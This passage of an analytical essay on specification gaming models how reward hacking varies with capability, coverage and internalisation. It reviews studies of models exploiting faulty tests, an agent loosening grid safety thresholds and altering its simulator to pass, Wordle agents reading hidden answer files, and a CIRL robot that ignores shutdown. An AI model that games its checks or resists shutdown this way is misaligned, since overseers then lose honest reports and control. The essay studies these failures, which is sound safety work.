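
Dᵢ = λ(rᵢ/wᵢ) + (1 − λ) if the score measures the quality, and 1 − λ if it doesn't.

Designers can often compute rᵢ from a reward model by measuring how much its output changes with quality i, and they can estimate wᵢ by asking experts or users. In one of the paper's examples, flattery, the reward model will give too much weight to user satisfaction if human raters can't easily tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one. User satisfaction then has a higher index than accuracy, and the model learns to please users.

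The paper states that, when all qualities respond to effort in the same way, a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. The four-quality example contradicts this, because the two measured qualities have an index of exactly 1 but receive 40 units of effort each, when the best amount is 25. Effort taken from the omitted qualities goes to the measured ones, so each index should be compared with the other indices rather than with 1. In the example, the threshold is the square root of the average squared index, which is 0.79.

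The error can reverse a prediction. If the first quality has a weight of 0.8 in the score, its index falls to 0.9, and the paper's rule predicts that the agent will put too little effort into it. But the agent still spends 35 units on it, well above 25.

A higher index also doesn't always mean more effort if the principal values some qualities more than others. A quality worth 4 with an index of 0.5 has an agent's weight of 2, so it gets more effort than a quality worth 1 with an index of 1, which has a weight of 1. The index is still useful for comparing how far effort departs from the best amount. With square-root production, the ratio of actual to best effort is proportional to the square of the index.

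### Does lower coverage mean a larger loss?

Wang and Huang argue that distortion grows as coverage falls, and they use this claim to predict that agents with more tools will game more. They cite Proposition 1 in support of the claim, but the proposition compares an agent with the ideal at one level of coverage and doesn't compare different levels.

The square-root example makes the comparison easy. Keep all the principal's weights at 1, let N be large and write c for coverage. With rᵢ = 1, the agent achieves this fraction of the best value:

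[c + (1 − c)(1 − λ)] / √[c + (1 − c)(1 − λ)²]

The first three columns of figures below give the relative shortfall from this formula. The last column changes one assumption, explained after the table.

| Coverage | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5, total score weight constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 2.9% | 10.7% | 13.4% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 22.6% | 29.3% | 10.6% |
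| 33.3% | 5.7% | 31.4% | 42.3% | 18.4% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 42.5% | 68.4% | 44.5% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 22.7% | 90.0% | 80.3% |

With λ = 0.5, the loss peaks at one-third coverage and then almost disappears. The claim is therefore false in general for the model as Wang and Huang set it up. With λ = 1, the loss rises steadily towards 100%. For λ between 0 and 1, the loss peaks at a coverage of (1 − λ)/(2 − λ), so the peak moves towards zero coverage as internalisation weakens.

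The peak appears because the score's weight on each measured quality stays at 1 however few qualities it measures. Suppose there are 100 qualities and the score measures one. The agent gives that quality a weight of 1 and the other 99 a weight of 0.5, which is almost the same balance as the principal's. The measured quality gets nearly four times its best amount of effort, but each of the others gets only about 3% less than its best amount. The score does little harm because it is such a small part of what motivates the agent.

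In the last column, the score's total weight stays constant as coverage falls, so each quality still measured gets more weight. If the score measures only one of 100 qualities, that quality has a reward weight of 100 and receives 99% of the effort. In this column, the loss rises steadily as coverage falls, even with λ = 0.5.

The constant total is probably the better assumption for most tests. A pass rate runs from 0 to 1 whether the tests cover four features or forty, so each feature counts for more when the tests cover fewer. Wang and Huang's claim holds for such a score in this example, but it requires an assumption they don't state. That assumption makes no difference when λ is 1, because then only the balance among the measured qualities matters.

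The same calculation casts doubt on another of their results, that coverage and internalisation are complements, so that improving internalisation helps more when coverage is low. If the score's weight on each quality is held constant, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 does help more at 10% coverage than at 50%, with an improvement of 65 percentage points compared with 24. But lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 helps less at 10% coverage (3.5 points) than at 50% (5.0 points). The general claim also fails if the total weight is held constant. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 then gives an improvement of 24 points at 10% coverage but only 10 points at 1%, where the score outweighs the other qualities even for an agent that cares a good deal about them.

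### One number can measure many requirements

Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single reward model could judge a whole piece of work and so cover every requirement. They reply that a single-number score measures only one dimension (K = 1), however the evaluator works. One number can't carry all the information in N qualities, and the agent can improve it in only one direction. They regard movement in any other direction as uncontrolled.

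This is mistaken because a score can rank work correctly without fully describing it. In the four-quality example, suppose the score is the sum of all four qualities. Nobody could recover the four qualities from that sum, yet it ranks every possible piece of work as the principal does. An agent with λ = 1 would spend 25 units on each quality and lose nothing. The agent could still raise one quality and lower another by the same amount without changing the score, but the principal is indifferent to that change. Economists have long known that a single number can represent any complete, consistent and continuous ranking of such alternatives.

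The claim also conflicts with the paper's own method, which derives a separate weight rᵢ for each quality from a single reward model's output. This method would make no sense if one output could reflect only one quality. K should count the qualities that affect the score, however many numbers the evaluator reports. Reporting fifteen SQL test results separately instead of as one overall pass rate would still leave the same combined queries untested.

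A single number does make it harder for a principal to correct the agent or repair the score, because it doesn't show which quality was poor. A real evaluator that gives an overall judgement may well overlook important qualities, but the harm then comes from the omission rather than from the use of a single number.

Even with K defined properly, full coverage doesn't guarantee a good result, as the cleaning-robot example showed. Suppose λ is 1 and the principal values four qualities equally. A score that measures all four with weights of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives a relative shortfall of 36%, while one that measures only three, with equal weights, gives 13.4%. The score with less coverage does better because the angle between its weights and the principal's, measured as in the previous section, is smaller. In this model, the agent achieves a fraction of the best value equal to the cosine of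 that angle.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) strengthens this point by extending the attribute model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to agents that care about all the attributes people care about. It finds conditions under which optimising a proxy can still be catastrophic. In a one-dimensional example, the state that scores highest on the proxy is the one people value least. Under weak optimisation the probabilities of different states fluctuate, but as optimisation gets stronger, nearly all the probability ends up on that state.

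### Measuring completeness in bits

One can also avoid counting requirements by measuring how much information the score contains about what the principal wants. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this measure for scores that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The score improves while the risk of a large blackout grows. Random changes to the code would be much less dangerous, since few of them would be deployed.

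Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information a score must contain for a fully capable agent that maximises it to stay above a chosen safety threshold. The bound is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and 1/p, where p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. A small p makes the bound large because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the score has to identify many safe ones.

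In Marklund and colleagues' simplest case, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, the principal wants at least a 50% chance of a safe one, and any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The first factor is about 2.3 bits, so the score needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the principal's wishes, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is not much data. They expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because they treat an outcome as an entire future, which might take terabytes to describe. But that expectation depends on how rare safe futures are and how rare attainable ones are, and they don't measure either.

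The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. The paper relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes so that the principal values everything in a group equally. It argues that the bound could remain huge, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, which makes a whole group as hard to reach as a single outcome. This argument holds for narrow groups, but a capable agent could almost always bring about some future in a broad group, such as "the safety thresholds stay where the engineers set them". If such broad groups captured what the principal cares about, 1/p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits.

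Limited capability can make even a poor score useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however small the nonzero limit on a score's information, some score within that limit, optimised to some level, gives a better result than the best policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the principal's wishes. They call this result "Goldilocks' Law". Their method keeps the agent close to such uninformed policies, much as a KL penalty does. A principal would still have to find a suitable score and level of optimisation, and a score that works at one level of capability may fail at a higher one.

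## Exploits and honest solutions as capability grows

In each model so far, capability meant one thing, such as a wider search or a larger budget of effort. A small formula can show how the gaming rate changes as a system gets better at both finding exploits and doing the work honestly. The formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published law.

### A formula with both abilities

Let c now stand for a system's capability. An honest solution to the task has difficulty d_h, and each exploit has difficulty d_x. The system solves the task honestly with probability p_h and finds any one exploit with probability p_x:

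p_h = σ(c − d_h) and p_x = σ(c − d_x)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It gives 50% when capability equals difficulty, 27% when capability is one unit below difficulty, and 12% when it is two units below.

The specification leaves m independent exploits open. The system tries honest work first. If that fails, it looks for exploits, and if it finds at least one, it uses it with probability q. The chance of missing all m exploits is (1 − p_x)^m, so

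gaming rate = q × (1 − p_h) × [1 − (1 − p_x)^m]

The rate counts successes, because finding an exploit here includes carrying it out. A more complete specification leaves fewer exploits open, so its m is smaller. If m is 0, the rate is 0 for any system. Nobody can count m for a real task, but real tasks differ in how much they leave open. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which studies records of agents' work, no agent hacked in any run of a task that used the AIME mathematics competition, while the benchmark's checks flagged most runs of a task about calling software functions.

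The table uses d_x = 2 and q = 0.8. The honest solution has difficulty 4, except in the last column, where it has difficulty 7.

| Capability c | Solves honestly (p_h) | Finds a given exploit (p_x) | Gaming rate, m = 1 | Gaming rate, m = 3 | Gaming rate, m = 1, d_h = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% | 9% | 25% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 38% | 28% | 56% | 30% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
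| 4.5 | 62% | 92% | 28% | 30% | 68% |
| 6 | 88% | 98% | 9% | 10% | 57% |

With difficulty 4, the gaming rate rises and then falls as capability c grows. At c = 0, the system can seldom find the exploit or do the work. At c = 3, it usually finds the exploit but usually can't do the work. At c = 6, it can usually do the work, so it rarely needs the exploit.

Removing some exploits helps less as systems become more capable. Going from three exploits to one cuts the rate by 62% at c = 0, 25% at c = 3 and 2% at c = 6. The strongest system finds a given exploit 98% of the time, so having one exploit available instead of three makes little difference.

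Beigi and colleagues observed something similar in training. They took copies of a partly trained model and patched two of the three loopholes in the tests, leaving a different one open for each copy. After 60 more training steps, the copies exploited the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of their solutions, depending on which one was open. The original run, with all three open, levelled off at about 65%. This effect is stronger than the one in the formula because the model also learned to concentrate on the loophole that still worked.

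The fall in the gaming rate also depends on the task staying the same. A system at c = 6 games 9% of the time on the easier task but 57% of the time on a task of difficulty 7. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that gaming generally fell as models solved more of the problems, but could not rule out that the gaming had only moved to harder tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found more exploits on harder variants of its tasks.

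### When capability widens or narrows the gap

A small increase in capability raises the chance of finding an exploit by some percentage and lowers the chance of failing honestly by some percentage. The gaming rate rises if the first percentage is larger and falls if the second is. With one exploit and logistic curves, the rate rises as long as

p_h < 1 − p_x

Gaming increases with capability as long as the system is less likely to solve the task than to miss the exploit. It peaks when these two probabilities are equal, which happens when capability is halfway between the difficulty of the exploit and the difficulty of the task, at c = 3 in the example. With three exploits, the system seldom misses all of them, so gaming peaks earlier, at about c = 2.3, where the rate is 62%.

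The peak rises as the honest work becomes harder relative to the exploit. With one exploit and q = 0.8, the rate peaks at 20% if the two are equally hard, at 43% if the honest work is two units harder, and at 68% if it is five units harder.

Suppose that any pass scores 1, and that a real solution is worth 1 and an exploit 0. The three gaps then change differently as capability grows. The average realised gap equals the gaming rate, so it widens and later narrows. The specification gap only widens, because a more capable system is more likely to be capable of an exploit. The shortfall is always zero, because the system turns to exploits only after honest work has failed. The principal therefore gets a false pass instead of an honest failure, but never loses a real solution.

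As capability (c) grows, passing results become more likely to be honest solutions, even while the gaming rate is rising. With one exploit, the share of passing results that are exploits falls from 84% at c = 0 to 61% at c = 3 and 10% at c = 6. The weakest system has the highest share but rarely passes.

Earlier work found a similar reversal as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 competition, collected eleven tasks on which larger language models did worse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on these tasks. On six of the eleven, performance fell with size and then recovered. The paper suggests that each task contains an easier "distractor task". In this explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models do the real one. *Inverse Scaling* (2023)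 describes the same three stages.

In one task, the model must break off a repeating pattern, and the distractor is to continue it. Models kept getting worse at this up to the largest size, and performance recovered only when the prompt included a worked example. Wei and colleagues call their explanation speculative. The distractor earned no score, so these results are evidence for the shape of the curve but are not examples of gaming.

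### Exploits that are related or unequal

The formula assumes that finding one exploit doesn't change the chance of finding another. If one insight reveals all three exploits, they count as one, and the rate at c = 0 is 9% instead of 25%. The number of loopholes therefore matters less when exploits are related, even for weak systems.

There is good evidence that training models on some types of exploit can make them more reliable at others. The research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. In *Investigating reward hacking*, it trained models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. The training generally made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, including types they had not been trained on.

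Knowledge of an exploit also carries over between tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with continuous memory. The models often played several games before finding the hidden answer file, but after hacking once they almost always hacked again. Selection may explain part of this, since runs with one hack are more likely to be those in which the model was already inclined to hack. But once the file's location is in memory, the model no longer has to search for it, so p_x is close to 1 for the rest of the session.

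The effect of closing exploits also depends on how difficult the remaining ones are. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that making an exploit harder to reach lowered the hacking rate, and the formula gives the same result. The gaming rate peaks at 43% if the only exploit left has difficulty 2, but never exceeds 11% if it has difficulty 5, one unit more than the honest work. So closing the easy exploits and leaving a hard one can reduce gaming a lot, even though closing two of three equally difficult ones does little against a strong system.

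### How often a system uses the exploits it finds

The formula keeps q at 0.8 for every system. Treating exploit use as probabilistic makes sense, because Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found in *BAITBENCH* that the same agent sometimes hacked and sometimes didn't on tasks with an identical structure. But q varies a great deal between systems, depending on training, the prompt and the weight a system gives to the intended objective.

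EleutherAI's experiment separates the ability to find exploits from the tendency to use them better than most. After training on exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new types of exploit when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5%. Dividing the second rate by the first suggests a q of about 0.7 for GPT-OSS and less than 0.15 for Qwen. These figures are rough because asking a model to look for exploits also makes it search harder.

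Beigi and colleagues found a similar separation in an instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B. It explained exploits better than any other model they compared, but it gamed less than the other instruction-trained models of about its size. In their main experiment, complete tests suppressed gaming without erasing the model's knowledge of exploits, which means that q collapsed but p_x did not.

Training can also raise q. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks in 0.6% of cases and a sibling model with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The extra training may also have made the sibling better at finding exploits. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against inferring an effect of model size from rates like these, since models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

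Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training against a faulty checker makes exploits more common. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are incorrect. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. The share h grows if and only if

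(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h × |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term is never negative. It grows with h because common exploits contribute more to each training update, which creates a feedback loop. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. If the first term is negative enough, it stops the growth.

In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind, each with its own parameter. The condition then reduces to h > 1/2, so training reinforces whichever kind of accepted response is already more common. In the illustration, h was 84% at c = 0, 61% at c = 3 and 10% at c = 6. Training on the faulty score would therefore push the two weaker systems towards the exploit and the strongest one towards honest work. In real networks the responses share parameters, so the turning point may lie elsewhere.

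Even so, the eventual fall in the gaming rate depends much more on the order in which the system tries things than on q. As long as the system tries honest work first, the gaming rate can't exceed the chance that honest work fails. At c = 6 that chance is 12%, so even a system that used every exploit it found would stay below the 43% peak.

### When exploits are cheaper than honest work

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave several coding models hard repair tasks in large software projects. The models typically began honestly and searched for the existing answer once their own effort stalled. Nearly every model searched for it at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui had removed the answers from the environment, so the study is evidence of attempts rather than successes. Gui also chose all twenty tasks for their difficulty, so the study doesn't show what the same models do with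 work they find easy.

The C compiler case goes against this order, because the agent wrote a partly working compiler before replacing it with the lookup table.

Suppose instead that the system looks for an exploit first, because exploits take less effort, and does honest work only when it finds none or declines to use the one it finds. The gaming rate is then q × [1 − (1 − p_x)^m], which no longer depends on p_h. The table compares the two orders for one exploit and an honest solution of difficulty 4.

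| Capability c | Gaming rate, honest work first | Gaming rate, exploit first | Real solutions, honest work first | Real solutions, exploit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 43% | 58% | 27% | 11% |
| 6 | 9% | 79% | 88% | 19% |

The gaming rate now rises with capability and never falls, and the shortfall is no longer zero. At c = 6, the system could have solved 88% of the tasks but delivers real solutions to only 19%, so the principal loses real solutions to 69% of the tasks because the system used exploits instead. The two orders give almost the same results for weak systems, so an observer who had tested only weak systems could not tell which kind of system would emerge later.

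In an intermediate case, where the exploit is the easier route in half of all runs, the gaming rate is about 9%, 51% and 44% at the three levels of capability, and it levels off at 40% as capability grows further. For very capable systems, the gaming rate therefore depends on how often they prefer an exploit to an honest solution they could have produced.

That preference seems to depend on relative effort. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested a prompt containing a hint that gave away the answer, and made the hint harder to use by turning it into a calculation. The paper concluded that a model hacks when the loophole is easier to explore than the task. If greater capability makes the honest solution easy too, the incentive to hack shrinks.

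Prasad and colleagues built three machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data. In one, records from the same user or device appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's past results instead of predicting new ones. Across seven agents, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. A prompt that warned against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

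Honest methods could learn something real on that task and on another with near-duplicate records, yet agents hacked in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs, respectively. On the third task, the data were pure noise, and agents hacked in only 16.3% of runs. The formula with honest work first would predict the most gaming on this third task, since no honest method can succeed there. The scoring rules explain part of the difference, because the judges counted reading the test labels as hacking only if the final solution relied on them. An agent could also honestly report that there was nothing to learn.

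The rates on the other two tasks may be high because an honest model predicts only part of each result, while the shortcut recovers the rest and so beats any honest score. A system that can pass a test suite honestly gains nothing by cheating, but an exploit can still improve an open-ended score, such as prediction error, speed or profit, beyond what the best honest work achieves. The formula with honest work first therefore fits pass-or-fail tasks better, and there is less reason to expect gaming to fall as capability grows when scores are open-ended.

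### Evidence for capability thresholds

Some exploits are too difficult for weak systems. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* predicts that the rate of difficult exploits will jump once models can carry them out. It leaves open how that rate will change as capability grows further.

In 2022, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on faulty rewards in four simulators to look for what they call *phase transitions*, points where behaviour changes in kind and performance on the true objective drops sharply. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator.

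| Simulator | Fault in the reward | True objective fell? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewarded speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic control | Gave health too little weight | No | No |
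| Pandemic control | Ignored political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (video game) | Gave smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (video game) | Penalised shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Counted health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it was politically damaging, which the reward did not measure. In the insulin simulator there was no sudden change. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk further but used more insulin, and the treatment cost more than it saved.

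A system's behaviour can change suddenly even when its skill at both the exploit and the honest solution grows smoothly. If it always picks the highest-scoring behaviour it can carry out, it will switch to the exploit as soon as the exploit scores higher than the honest solution. The car on the highway ramp may be an example, since stopping the car produced a higher average speed than any honest merging could.

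The results also depended on the measure of capability. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm under the reward that underweighted smooth movement. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on a reward with this fault, its score on the true objective first rose and then fell.

They also tried to detect harmful networks by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of the five faulty rewards in these tests. Observing a network's behaviour before a transition, or measuring how far it departs from familiar behaviour, may therefore give little warning.

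Beigi and colleagues offer more recent evidence and a possible warning sign. PRIME is their name for the combined ability to judge correctness, predict the evaluator's verdict and explain exploits. They score it as the share of known exploits for which a model does all three well. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 after the same training on faulty tests.

| Parameters | PRIME score | Gaming rate |
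|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Substantial gaming appeared only in models that could reason about their evaluator. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from two other families had similar scores and gaming rates, so the pattern is not unique to Qwen.

The PRIME score also predicted gaming during the main training run, passing 35% about 40 steps before sustained gaming began. Earlier versions of the model that gamed less than 5% of the time but had high PRIME scores were gaming 37% of the time 20 steps later.

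An intervention suggests that the ability is partly a cause of the gaming. Beigi and colleagues identified and removed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with the three parts of PRIME. The gaming rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. Ordinary failures became more common, as one would expect if the model had been using some of the exploits on problems it couldn't solve.

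Three model sizes are too few to show a true threshold. The illustrative formula contains only smooth curves, but with one exploit it gives 9% at c = 0 and 43% at c = 3, a jump similar to the one between the two smaller models. The gaming rate was still rising at 14 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether it falls at larger sizes.

Reaching a given size does not guarantee that a model will game its specification. EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on its own exploitable problems. The models learned to game very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

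## Inferring what the specification omits

The formula in the previous section left out understanding of intent. A system that can infer what the principal left unsaid could treat an incomplete specification almost as if it were complete, so open exploits would matter much less. This is the best reason to expect capability to narrow the gap. People already do something like this with each other's requests, nearly all of which are incompletely specified.

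### How people complete a contract

A *complete contingent contract* would state what the agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people rarely write one because they can't foresee every circumstance, drafting is costly, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out the buyer's wish not to pay for rotten ones. The parties also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecification as routine and largely unavoidable.

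"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract didn't mention vases either would walk around it. Law and custom add an implied term to the contract, and the worker can predict what that term is.

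A fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would be a poor substitute. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would mind about the vase, unless the patients believe it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want systems that can predict what a community would condemn in a particular case, whatever its norms are. That ability should improve with general capability.

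### The stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this kind of interpretation into a calculation. The robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. It assumes that she chose a reward that leads to good behaviour, by her own lights, in the environments she had in mind. For each reward she might have intended, it works out how likely she would have been to write the one she did, and then applies Bayes' rule:

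P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w̃ is the stated reward, w is a candidate for the intended reward, and M is the design environment. φ̃ counts what the robot does on average in M when it follows the stated reward, such as how many steps it takes on grass. w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the intended reward. β is how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have stated, which normalizes the probability.

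Suppose, with invented numbers, that the design environment has two routes to a target, a six-step shortcut over grass and an eight-step detour over dirt. Each step reduces the designer's reward by 1, and β is 1. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds it walking on grass, in which case the shortcut reduces her reward by another 5. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that lava would destroy it, which would reduce her reward by 100. She can state a reward that penalises grass, which produces the detour, or one that doesn't, which produces the shortcut, and she chooses the first.

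If she minds grass, the detour is worth −8 to her and the shortcut −11, so she would state this reward with probability e⁻⁸/(e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹¹), or 95%. If she doesn't mind, the shortcut is worth −6 and the probability is 12%. The chance that she minds grass therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

The robot still puts the chance that lava is dangerous at 1%. The design environment had no lava, so no reward she could have stated would have led the robot onto it, and the value of lava cancels out of the formula. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her leaving it out of the reward, whereas a robot that took the stated reward literally would treat lava as harmless.

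The robot then meets a new map, where the six-step shortcut crosses lava and the eight-step detour doesn't. The shortcut's expected reward is −6 − 1 = −7 and the detour's is −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks into the lava even though its inference was correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst reward it considers plausible. For the shortcut that is −106, so the robot takes the detour.

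In their simulations, robots that combined the inference with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a version that more closely resembles specification gaming, two sensors always agreed in the design environment, but at test time some lava cells looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot could go to these lava cells, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed. A coding agent could reason in the same way about the key-value store described earlier. Because the benchmark's values are predictable, it can't distinguish a program that stores values from one that regenerates them, so a high score is no evidence that the principal would accept either program.

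The drawback of cautious planning is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Capability should help here, because a system that has already learned what lava does would start well above 1% and wouldn't have to avoid everything new.

### Asking and deferring

A system that is unsure what the principal wants can also ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about the reward from the person, who has a reason to teach it.

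In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the robot started with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely and assumed she was making the most valuable items she could, it would estimate a paperclip's value at 0.75 and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a small study in which people did better at a shared task with a robot that expected them to teach than with one that didn't.

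*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same group, applies the idea to deference. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing the action is worth 6 on average if she always decides correctly, because she permits it only when it is good for her.

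Whether the robot should wait depends on how uncertain it is and how good her judgement is. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 40%. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if her error rate is below 5%. Better inference therefore weakens the incentive to defer. That can be reasonable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that infers preferences can always do better than a literally obedient one when the person is imperfect, but it also examines how the robot's performance degrades when its model of the person is wrong.

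### When the model of the designer is wrong

In the lava example, suppose the robot wrongly believes that the design environment contained a lava shortcut. A designer who thought lava dangerous would almost certainly have penalised it there, so the robot takes the missing penalty as evidence that lava is safe. Even if it started out 99% sure that lava was dangerous, the formula would make it almost completely certain of the opposite. Planning for the worst plausible reward wouldn't help, because the true reward would no longer seem plausible. Being better at the calculation wouldn't help either, because the robot is already calculating correctly from a false premise.

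*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs a similar failure of deference. A risky action is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's reward, so the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about which case applies, and it ignores an instruction to shut down. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, she would do better not to use the robot. A hard-wired off switch makes the robot worth using again, provided the robot can't avoid the situations in which the switch works.

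*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that inferring rewards from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the model of how people choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three main models of human choice is robust to small perturbations. These results concern guarantees, so they don't show that such inference usually fails. People understand each other fairly well with imperfect models. But experienced developers often fill gaps in a specification with knowledge of their own organisation, and Krentsel and colleagues point out that coding agents often lack this knowledge. An agent may also infer a requirement that nobody has. In their example, a data store deletes entries after thirty days because the agent made up that rule.

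### From knowing to acting

A system with a perfect model of its principal's wishes might still not act on them. In the vase example, the worker knows that breaking the vase would be wrong, and she might also have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore ask for two abilities, one to predict which actions a community would condemn and another to give those actions negative weight. They think fines and dismissals would be hard to apply to an AI system, and suggest building in a counterpart to guilt.

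Inverse reward design and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assume this motivation. They define the robot's objective as the human's reward, so the robot's internalisation, 1 − λ, is 1, and it can fail only through faulty knowledge. Training a model on a score doesn't ensure that its objective is the human's reward.

The argument that capability narrows the gap through inference therefore needs three premises. A more capable system must infer unwritten requirements more accurately, it must give them some weight, and that weight must not fall as capability rises. A small invented example shows how they interact. An exploit scores 1, and honest work scores 0.8 and has an intended value of 0.8. The exploit's intended value is 1 if the principal would accept it and 0 otherwise. The system believes with probability u that the principal would reject it. If it weighs score and estimated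 intended value by λ and 1 − λ, the exploit is worth 1 − u(1 − λ) to it and honest work is worth 0.8. It therefore works honestly only if

u × (1 − λ) > 0.2

| System | Belief that the exploit is unwanted (u) | Internalisation (1 − λ) | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Exploit |
| Stronger, same internalisation | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Honest work |
| Stronger, lower internalisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 | Exploit |

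The third premise is slightly stronger than necessary. In this example, the stronger system's internalisation could fall from 0.50 to 0.22 and the system would still work honestly.

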